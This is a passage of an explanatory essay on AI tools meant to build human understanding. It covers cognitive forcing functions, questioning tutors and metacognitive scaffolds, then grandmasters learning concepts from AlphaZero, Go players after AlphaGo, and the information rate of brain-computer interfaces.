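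*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) summarises 34 papers and the discussion among 56 researchers and designers at an April 2025 workshop held during CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. It calls for AI tools that protect people's thinking from the effects of automation and also improve it. Many of the designs it describes help with obstacles as they come up, so that users reason forward to their own solution instead of reasoning backwards from a finished one to check whether it is right.

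The workshop also left many research questions open. Researchers still need better definitions and measures of things like critical thinking, and studies that follow users for much longer. They also don't know how much extra effort a tool should require from users, or when.

### Answering before the assistant does

People who see an AI system's advice immediately often judge it by their general opinion of the system, without thinking about the case in front of them. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts this habit at the moment of decision. Doctors have used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

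Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system gave advice with reasons, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In one design, people had to answer before they saw the advice, and could then change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and another showed it only if they clicked a button. These are the percentages of answers that named the right ingredient:

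| | All meals | Meals where the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 42 | 49 |
| **Advice shown at once** | 56 | 8 |
| **Forcing designs** | 57 | 27 |

When the advice was wrong, people did much better with the forcing designs than with immediate advice, though still much worse than people who had no AI. Across all meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower with forcing designs than with immediate advice when the advice was good, which nearly cancelled the benefit.

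The three forcing designs had similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute. People found these designs more complex, and those who most liked or trusted a design tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, the designs clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking when the advice was wrong.

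The results show that forcing can make people less gullible, but nobody took a test afterwards, so they don't show that it teaches people anything about food. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without the model.

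### Hints and questions

In the school trial, a chatbot that gave hints avoided most of the harm that a plain chatbot caused, which is good evidence for giving hints. Some designers go further and build assistants that only ask questions, hoping students will work out the answer themselves.

*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) compared four GPT-4o-based assistants in a study of 132 introductory programming students. None of the assistants would write a complete solution. Two gave brief, direct explanations, and two only asked questions. One assistant of each kind received the problem and the student's code, while the other received only the student's messages.

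Students rated the questioning assistant that could see their code as least helpful for finishing the tasks, with an average of 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the other three assistants. Students whose questioning assistant couldn't see their code sent it 11 messages per problem, more than twice as many as any other group.

Afterwards, the students had to find and explain a bug in a program they had already worked on. The program added up the numbers around a cell in a grid but failed near the edges. The group with the lowest-rated assistant had the smallest share of full explanations, though the difference could have been due to chance.

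This suggests that a frustrating tutor isn't necessarily a good one. It doesn't show that questions are useless, because the study had no comparison group that worked without AI or could get complete solutions from the assistant. Eastwood and colleagues also cite a study by Tran and others in which slower, question-based help produced larger learning gains, especially for students who knew less to begin with. But a question helps only if the student can make progress on it. One student complained of "circle reasoning", in which the assistant kept answering questions with more questions. It would be sensible for an assistant to explain something after the student has failed once or twice.

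AI companies have put similar ideas into ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), citing the companies' announcements, describes all three as emphasising guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. It cites no independent trial of any of them. The nearest evidence comes from tutors that researchers built, and it is mixed. The physics students described earlier learned more from a carefully designed tutor than from a good class, while Eastwood's students got no clear benefit from questions. A school therefore can't tell how much its students will learn from a promise of "guiding questions" alone.

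### Making users say what they want

A metacognitive scaffold is a feature that helps people plan and monitor their own thinking. Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research built one into a writing assistant that used GPT-5.3. When someone asked for a brief on a four-day working week, the assistant showed a panel of questions before drafting: who would read the brief, what message it should convey and what the reader should do as a result. Another panel offered ways to analyse the question, possible structures and important issues to cover. The user's choices then guided the draft.

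In the experiment, 297 people each wrote two workplace briefs with AI. About half, chosen at random, had the panels for the first brief, and nobody had them for the second. Another language model marked the briefs from 1 to 4 and scored the panel group 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 higher on the second. Human raters, who marked a fifth of the briefs, found larger gaps of about 0.44 and 0.43. The panel group also gave the assistant clearer goals on the second brief, so they seem to have learned something about directing an AI system.

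People spent 28 minutes on the first brief with the panels and 16 without. They also rated the assistant about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale, and reported more mental effort while the panels were there.

Three days later, Kewenig and colleagues asked everyone what they had written about. Only 159 people replied. Of these, 65 per cent of the people who had used the panels could name the topic of the first brief, compared with 46 per cent of the others. Naming the topic is a very low standard, and the people with the panels had spent longer on that brief. But the result does show how little people can remember after using an ordinary assistant, since more than half couldn't name the topic of something they had submitted three days earlier. A better test of understanding would be to have participants defend their recommendations to a sceptical city council.

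### Showing people how they use the assistant

Maier and colleagues tried giving people information about their own behaviour. Their 704 participants practised ten fraction problems with an AI assistant, then solved six more without help. The assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only to people who asked for it.

After each practice problem, some participants read short feedback on how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. The feedback also suggested something to notice about their own understanding on later problems. Other participants got points instead. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

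| | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| **No assistant** | – | 65% |
| **Assistant only** | 18% | 62% |
| **Assistant with feedback** | 13% | 67% |
| **Assistant with points** | 15% | 58% |
| **Assistant with both** | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for an answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. These results are promising but tentative. Maier and colleagues had decided in advance to test only for an improvement, and the effect on test scores would not have been statistically significant under the more common test, which allows for a change in either direction.

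The points had no clear effect on either outcome. People with points used the assistant less overall, but didn't clearly shift from asking for answers to asking for guidance. The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. People who had asked for one answer asked for the next one 70 per cent of the time without feedback and 56 per cent of the time with it. The feedback didn't make people noticeably better at predicting their own test scores.

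Feedback seems to add little mental effort, since people who received it reported about as much as people with the plain assistant. But it brought them only to about the level of people who had practised without AI. The plain assistant did little measurable harm in the first place, perhaps because it started with guidance and made people ask for the answer, which fewer than 40 per cent of them ever did.

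### Assistants that argue

Language models tend to agree with their users, so a user's mistakes can easily go uncorrected. Advait Sarkar, another Microsoft researcher, has proposed AI "provocateurs" that challenge people's thinking instead. For example, if a manager was about to choose the cheapest supplier, the assistant could point out that all of the supplier's goods pass through one port, and ask what he would do if the port closed.

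Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ian Drosos, Sarkar and others, whose title claims that provocations "help restore critical thinking" to work done with AI. Thinking more critically during a task should help people understand it, but only testing them without AI could confirm that. The synthesis reports no such test for assistants that argue with the user.

The quality of the objections will probably matter a great deal. If the assistant objects to everything, its objections won't show the manager where his reasoning is weak, and he will soon click past them. He may also resent the good ones. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), by Ahana Ghosh, Sarkar and others, compared ways to make people examine an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. According to Kewenig and colleagues, the method that reduced overreliance the most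 wasn't the one people found most helpful.

### Reasoning that users can edit

An assistant can also show its steps and let the user change them, much as Carter and Nielsen's font tool let people adjust boldness directly. Kewenig and colleagues describe two versions of this by Majeed Kazemitabaar and others, one that divided an AI system's work into assumptions, a plan and code, and another that divided it into smaller steps. Both made it easier for people to steer and check the work. Another tool, CoLadder, links a programmer's intentions to the matching pieces of code, and there is some evidence that it helped people understand the code.

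The reasoning steps an assistant shows must affect its answer. A language model can write a neat list of reasons that had little to do with how it reached its answer. If the user changes an assumption and the assistant recalculates everything that follows from it, she can learn which conclusions depend on which assumptions. She can't learn this if the answer stays the same whatever she changes.

Tim Zindulka and colleagues argue that moving objects on a screen takes less effort than describing a change in words, and leaves people more attention for higher-level thinking. But they suspect skipping the description could remove some useful thinking, because people often work out what they want by writing it down. A designer could ask users to explain important changes in a sentence, and let them make minor ones with a slider.

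### One contract, read with two assistants

Suppose Nadia, who runs a café, is about to lease a coffee machine for £180 a month from 1 January 2027. The minimum term is 36 months. After that, the lease renews for another 12 months unless the leasing company receives written notice at least 90 days before the last day of the term. Nadia also needs the company's consent to transfer the lease. She has never read a contract like this, and she asks an AI assistant whether she can stop after three years.

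An answer-giving assistant tells Nadia she can, as long as the company receives her notice by 2 October 2029. The answer is correct and takes a few seconds. She puts the date in her calendar and signs.

An assistant designed to build understanding first asks the café owner what might change for her over the next three years, and she says she may sell the café in 2028. It then shows her the lease's term and renewal clauses and asks when she would have to give notice. She answers 31 December 2029. The assistant highlights the words "at least 90 days before", and she counts back to 2 October. When she moves the notice date one day later on a timeline, the end of the lease moves to December 2030, which adds £2,160 to the cost.

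The assistant then asks Nadia what will happen to the machine if she sells. She had assumed the buyer would take over the lease, so the assistant points her to the clause on transfers. She realises the company could refuse the transfer. If she sold at the end of June 2028, she might have to pay £3,240 over another 18 months for a machine she no longer used. She decides to negotiate that clause before signing.

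Finally, the assistant hides the timeline and asks her when the deadline would be if the machine arrived late and the 36 months started on 1 February. She works out that it would move to 2 November. The assistant confirms this and adds that she has practised interpreting the clauses but not finding them, because it found them for her.

All this might take 15 minutes. If Nadia signs one lease in ten years, she may not need most of what she learned, and the assistant should give her the date whenever she asks. A better answer-giving assistant could also have warned her about the sale. In that case, the slower assistant's main advantage would be that she could understand her next lease with less help.

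### When users prefer the quick answer

Many of these designs require effort that a rival assistant doesn't, and people can easily switch. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Denny, Porter and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant given to 885 programming students. It normally gave guided help, but students could press "See Solution" to get a direct answer. Half of them did so on at least one of the three problems, and 14 per cent on all three.

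Participants in other studies felt the same temptation. In Eastwood's experiment, 20 of the 132 students admitted to using another chatbot, mostly because the one they had wasn't giving them enough guidance. Kewenig and colleagues offered a £20 bonus for each brief ranked in the top five, but 40 per cent of participants still copied much of the task's wording into the assistant for the second brief. People who had used the planning panels did this almost as often as people who hadn't (37 per cent compared with 44 per cent).

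Designers can reply that people are poor judges of what helps them. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, when they actually learned more from active classes. That finding is a good reason not to choose a tool by its ratings alone, but a low rating isn't evidence that a tool works, as Eastwood's lowest-rated assistant shows.

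Another reply is to make the effort optional. Dinesh Ayyappan and David Joyner have explored letting students switch between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question". Maier and colleagues would keep complete answers available but make people ask for them, and show feedback by default so that nobody has to choose a learning mode. This seems most practical for a general assistant, because someone who only needs a date from a contract can still get it.

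Kewenig and colleagues suggest making the benefits easier to see while people work. Some of their participants disliked having to specify everything at the start, so a better version might spread the choices over the whole draft. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask whether useful reflection has to be difficult. Nadia's timeline, for instance, might be easier to use than the clause it illustrates.

The experiments can't show which of these replies is right, because they were short and usually gave participants money or course credit. A better trial would offer people an assistant for several months, let them stop using it, and then test everyone without AI, including those who stopped. Suppose a strict assistant raises test scores by 10 points among people who keep using it, but only 20 per cent do, while a more relaxed one raises scores by only 3 points but keeps 90 per cent of its users. If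 neither affects the scores of people who stop, the average gain is 2 points for the strict assistant and 2.7 for the relaxed one. Researchers who tested only the people who kept using each assistant would recommend the strict one, despite its smaller average gain.

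## Learning from a system that is better than any person

The assistant could teach Nadia about her lease because people already understood leases. Teaching is harder when a system has found something that nobody knows, as AlphaFold may have done with protein folding. Someone first has to find the idea inside the system and then test whether people can learn it.

Chess and Go are good places to try this. The best programs have been far stronger than any person for years, so they may contain ideas that are new to people. A player's moves are also easy to grade. Professionals normally play without a program's help, so their games test their own skill.

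### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. People would have little hope of understanding the network if it had developed nothing like the ideas they use in chess. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such ideas in the network with a technique called probing.

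The network turns a chess position into thousands of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. A probe is a simple formula that tries to predict a fact about the position from the numbers in one layer. For example, a probe for mobility, or how freely a side's pieces can move, looks like this:

mobility ≈ *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*z*<sub>3</sub> + …

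Each *z* is one of the network's numbers, and each *w* is a weight that the researchers fit to positions where they know the answer. Conventional chess engines contain formulas for mobility, king safety and many other human concepts, so they can supply those answers automatically.

The probes recovered many human concepts reliably. They often did better with the network's inner layers than with the raw description of the board, which suggests that the network had partly computed the concept. McGrath and colleagues also probed AlphaZero at different stages of training. Early on, its rating of a position depended mostly on which pieces each side had left, and king safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

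A successful probe doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses a concept, because the numbers inside the network could contain information about king safety that has no effect on its moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing finds correlations rather than causes. The probes' predictions were also imperfect, so whatever AlphaZero has learned about king safety may not quite match the human idea.

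*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found less overlap in another program, which plays at grandmaster level and uses the same type of network as a language model. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, to which they attribute the program's superior play. The deeper layers may lack these concepts, or may represent them in a form that the researchers' methods couldn't detect.

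### Finding an idea that has no name

Probing works only for concepts that researchers already know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ones. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal space, as the font tool does with "bolder". But they couldn't collect examples of an idea that nobody had named, so they used AlphaZero's choices instead.

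From any position, AlphaZero's search explores many continuations and settles on one. Suppose a layer had three numbers (one of the layers they used has 16,384). After one move of the preferred continuation the numbers are (4, 1, 2), and after one move of a rejected continuation they are (1, 3, 2). The direction (1, 0, 0) gives the preferred continuation a score of 4 and the rejected one a score of 1, so it might represent something that AlphaZero's plan increases. To count as a candidate, a direction has to favour the preferred continuation at every step:

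*v*·*z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v*·*z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t*

Here *v* is the direction, and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> are the network's numbers after *t* moves of the preferred continuation and the rejected one. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. Many directions could meet these conditions, so they look for one that uses as few of the network's numbers as possible. They also include rejected continuations that branch off later, which makes an accidental match less likely.

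Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the other.

They then tested whether another network could learn each candidate. They collected more positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred continuation from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A concept counted as useful if the student learned faster from its examples than from the random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

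To check that the remaining concepts were new, Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each one from patterns in grandmasters' games and, separately, from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the more accurate reconstruction, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both filters.

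"New" here means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits human games. Someone may still have thought of it, so it was useful to ask strong players too. The players in the study described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural".

### Teaching four grandmasters

The players were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts and first attempted four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

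| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(Schut and colleagues report the last change as 6 points, but it is 9 by their counts.) Overall, the players improved from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent.

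In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop straight to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where Black may want to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, but the pawn move has weakened the protection around Black's king, so White can later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade. Here the trade gives White the better position, though White would be lost if the pawn had not moved to h6.

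The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues asked all the players to describe their thinking, but didn't test whether he could explain why the sacrifice worked. They could have shown him the same position with the pawn back on its original square and asked whether he would still give up the queen. Someone who had learned only that AlphaZero tends to make surprising sacrifices would probably get this wrong.

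Even the researchers struggle to describe what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They suggest the concept involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term gains, but admit that this may not capture it fully. The grandmaster may therefore have learned a skill that nobody can put into words, like the doctors who spot tumours in X-rays.

It is also possible that he didn't learn this concept at all. The players may have realised that the puzzles had strange answers and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think top players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. The second set may also have been easier by chance, since each concept had so few puzzles.

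A control group of grandmasters would have helped. The researchers also trained the student network on random positions as a control, but they did nothing similar for the grandmasters. They could have taught some of the players from puzzles based on *other* AlphaZero concepts. If those players had improved just as much, the gain would have come from a general lesson about how AlphaZero plays.

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in that average) of 0.12. But with results this mixed, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. They fairly call the study a proof of concept, because it makes it plausible that people can learn ideas taken from inside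 a superhuman system but can't show how much they learn or how long the learning lasts.

### Ideas that the filters removed

Schut and colleagues first selected ideas that a student could learn from examples, so their success does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people cannot learn.

The 97.6 per cent isn't an estimate of what people can't grasp, either. Some of the rejected directions were probably useless, or applied to only one position. Others may represent things the student network had already learned. The student was a version of AlphaZero, so it may have learned some ideas that no person could, and failed to learn others that a grandmaster would find easy.

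The search missed some ideas because it looked only for concepts that are straight directions in the network's space and use few of its numbers. It also treated each plan as the result of a single concept. If AlphaZero's best plans depend on hundreds of small considerations at once, this method would overlook what makes them hard to understand. A fairer estimate would require teaching people a random sample of AlphaZero's plans, including ones that failed the filters.

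### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides much more data, because professionals have been learning from superhuman programs for about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game.

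They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to rate each move. If KataGo's best move gave a 60 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gave 57 per cent, the player lost 3 points and scored 97. Average scores had changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) had studied about 751,000 moves by 1,242 professionals and also found that moves improved after a superhuman program became publicly available.

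Players also departed from known openings sooner. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, so the gap almost disappeared. These changes are small, but they accumulate over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

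Players could have achieved this by memorising the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- About 60 per cent of the players' moves differed from KataGo's first choice. These moves improved too.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that was new to the record. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's best moves, when a memorised sequence should have been less help.
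- When the researchers added 600,000 computer moves to the record, as if programs had played them before 2016, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These results make it unlikely that memory explains everything, but it could still explain part of the result in each test. Players may have memorised a program's second choice, or the best replies to common mistakes. The second test has a bigger weakness, because players can memorise a long sequence for one corner and use it in a game where everything else is new.

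In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the AI KataGo by two games to one with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He said winning an even game is "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. In the second game he followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He then started and won a fight in the centre, where memory would have been less useful.

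He blamed his loss in the first game partly on an early move by KataGo that he had never seen. In an interview with Seoul Shinmun the next month, he said that top players memorise most of the program's best moves, but the winners are those who best digest them and make them their own. This is a champion's opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the earlier argument that people need a store of familiar patterns to think with.

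Henrik Karlsson points out in a blog post that the improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when the open-source program Leela Zero appeared. Players could then run a superhuman program themselves, with tools that showed how it chose its moves. This may have helped them understand the moves, but it also gave them far more moves to memorise, so the timing doesn't settle the dispute.

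Professionals have become better at Go without a program's help, and probably not just by remembering more. There is much less evidence that they can explain what they have learned. Even top players, including Shin Jin-seo, don't understand all of the programs' moves, according to a 2026 MIT Technology Review article that towforce (2026) quotes on a chess forum. Researchers could test whether professionals understand a surprising KataGo move by asking them what it is for. They could then move a different stone and ask whether KataGo's move still works.

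### Beyond games

Schut and colleagues think their method could be adapted to other kinds of system, but they didn't try this. Chess made the method easier to apply. AlphaZero's search provided both preferred and rejected continuations. The researchers could generate as many puzzles as they needed, and grandmasters are used to learning from puzzles.

A version of this method for AlphaFold might look for a direction in its network that changes when one amino acid in a protein changes. Biologists could study examples and then predict the effects of changes they hadn't seen. AlphaZero's move is a good enough answer for a chess puzzle because AlphaZero wins, but researchers would have to check the answers about proteins in a laboratory. Otherwise, a biologist who learned to imitate AlphaFold could also learn its mistakes and any shortcuts it takes.

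Conversation might also help. One complaint in the LessWrong discussion *how go players disempower themselves to ai* is that Go programs are poor partners for reviewing a game because they communicate only through moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters try their own moves against AlphaZero during the lesson to find out why their ideas fail. A language model could also answer questions in words, although its explanation might have little to do with how it reached its answer.

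When a system produces a proof, people may not need to look inside the system, because they can study the proof itself. Anthropic's two mathematicians did this with Claude's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis.

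## What brain-computer interfaces carry between person and machine

Most of today's brain-computer interfaces read attempted movements, and a few send simple sensations back. This is much less than Elon Musk wants from Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He has said that fingers are too slow, and that Neuralink's purpose is to build "a high-bandwidth interface to the brain" so that people can live in symbiosis with AI. The aim is for people to communicate with AI more directly than grandmasters did when they learned AlphaZero's ideas by looking at moves on a board.

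### From an attempted word to a word on a screen

*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes one of the most accurate speech interfaces. Its user is a man with advanced ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He can no longer speak clearly, but he can still try to, and the system turns his attempts into words.

| Stage | What comes from him | What the equipment supplies |
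|---|---|---|
| **Electrodes** | Neurons fire as he tries to move his lips, tongue and jaw | Four arrays of 64 electrodes pick up the voltage nearby |
| **Features** | The pattern of firing | A summary of each fraction of a second, such as how often the voltage at each electrode crossed a threshold |
| **Decoder** | Differences in firing between one attempted sound and another | An estimate, every 80 milliseconds, of which speech sound he is attempting, based on earlier recordings of his brain |
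| **Language model** | A string of sounds, some of them misread | Spelling, vocabulary and a sense of which words usually go together |
| **Screen and voice** | A check that these are the words he meant | Text that appears as he tries to speak, then an imitation of his own voice |

When a man uses a brain-computer interface to talk about his tea, the decoder may not be able to distinguish "cold" from "gold", because the two words begin with almost the same tongue movement. A language model then picks "cold" because people say it about tea far more often. This corrects many errors, but if he was admiring the tea's colour and meant "gold", the model could replace his unusual remark with a common one, and nobody else would notice. He therefore needs to see the words before the system speaks them and to have an easy way to reject them.

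Interfaces that read more than attempted speech would need even more checking. Jiang points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) that a word can be active in the brain when a person is reading it silently, holding it back, or has it as only one of several they might say. A clearer recording doesn't show whether the person wants to send the word. Erin Kunz and her colleagues, who decoded some imagined speech in 2025, tried a password that kept their decoder off until the participant imagined saying "chitty chitty bang bang".

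### Speed and accuracy

These are some of the best published results from implants. The speech accuracy figures come from *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, an August 2026 review, and the handwriting and cursor typing figures come from *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*.

| Interface | Words a minute | Accuracy |
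|---|---|---|
| **Speech (the man with ALS)** | About 32 in conversation | 97.5% of words, over more than eight months |
| **Speech (Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*)** | 62 | 76% of words |
| **Speech with an animated face** | 78 | 75% of words |
| **Imagined handwriting** | 18 | 94% of characters, or over 99% with autocorrection |
| **Typing with a cursor** | 8 | Speed counts correct characters only |

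The first two speech systems had a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but the third had only 1,024, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The same review puts smartphone typing at 36 words a minute and ordinary conversation at 160. Each speech result comes from one participant, so another patient might do much better or worse.

To compare such different devices, engineers often measure information in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. English is so predictable that a letter or space carries only about 1 bit on average, so a five-letter word and the space after it carry about 6. At 62 words a minute, the interface therefore carries:

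(62 words ÷ 60 seconds) × 6 bits per word ≈ 6 bits per second

That is an upper limit, because it counts wrong words as if they were right. It also counts only the part of each word that a listener couldn't have predicted. The software can use a language model to fill in many of the predictable letters without deciding what the message is.

The same calculation gives 1.5 bits a second for handwriting and about 0.7 for typing with a cursor. Pointing tests use a different measure, based on how quickly and precisely people hit targets. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports about 5 or 6 bits a second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with an interface that needs no surgery. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second in the company's own pointing test.

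### Ten bits a second

The person's own limits may partly explain why the rate is only 6 bits a second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A typist copying 120 words a minute produces 10 bits a second by their count, which ignores spaces. A person speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces 13.

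"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he had, and concludes that he could just use a telephone. For a person who can't speak, going from 62 words a minute to 160 would be a huge improvement, but that is a gain of about two and a half times, and it would only bring them up to the speed at which other people talk.

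Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that slow fingers and mouths don't explain the limit, because people also take in information at about 10 bits a second when they hardly have to move. His evidence includes contests in which people solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One champion looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or roughly 12 a second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards reached almost 18 bits a second.

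This answers the complaint about fingers well, but both contests also test memory, and 10 bits a second is a very rough figure. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 for speech if one counts sounds and about 13 if one counts words. Either way, the rate is in the tens of bits a second, and nobody has measured thousands.

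No one has measured thoughts that never affect what a person does or remembers, and Jiang accepts that such hidden thought could be faster. Zheng and Meister doubt it, partly because even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, even though considering them all at once would be a great advantage. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the limit.

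Another neuroscientist, Britton Sauerbrei, accepted the estimate for conscious tasks but objected in The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out unconscious control, such as the constant adjustments people make as they walk. An interface for someone who wants to walk again may need to carry those adjustments too.

Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, also argues for building faster interfaces. His company, Paradromics, makes implants, so he has a stake in the answer. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a detailed picture to read a number plate even though the number takes very little data to send. Similarly, an implant may need thousands of electrodes to recover a few bits reliably. Jiang agrees, and expects more electrodes to bring large gains at first and smaller ones later, as the person's speed at forming and confirming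 messages becomes the limit.

Angle also argues that people care about more than the decision. In his imaginary fairground game, a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each throw expresses a one-bit decision, so a paralysed player could tell a robot "left". But that would take away most of the fun. This is a convincing reason to restore movement and sight, but it doesn't show that a faster interface would help anyone think.

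The number of bits in a message is also a poor measure of how much thought went into it. A judge who says "guilty" after a month-long trial conveys about one bit. At 13 bits a second, Buckmaster's half-hour call to Tao carried at most about 23,000 bits, or three kilobytes, but that was enough to convey the main ideas of a proof to someone who already knew most of the mathematics.

### When the software finishes the movement

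When a person can send only a few bits, software can help them do more with those bits by inferring their goal. Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Participants wore an EEG cap, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. EEG needs no surgery, but its signal is weak and noisy. Three of the four participants had no disability, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down.

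In the first task, participants steered a cursor to one of eight targets by making or attempting movements, such as moving the left leg, and had to hold it there for half a second. The AI "copilot" inferred which target they were aiming for and helped guide the cursor. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the copilot made the participants without a disability 2.1 times as fast at hitting targets, and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast.

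In the second task, participants used a robot arm to put blocks on crosses marked on a table. A camera helped the software find the blocks and crosses. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a suitable block, it picked the block up automatically, and it put the block down the same way near a cross. Without the copilot, participants had to hold the arm over the right place to make it pick up or put down a block.

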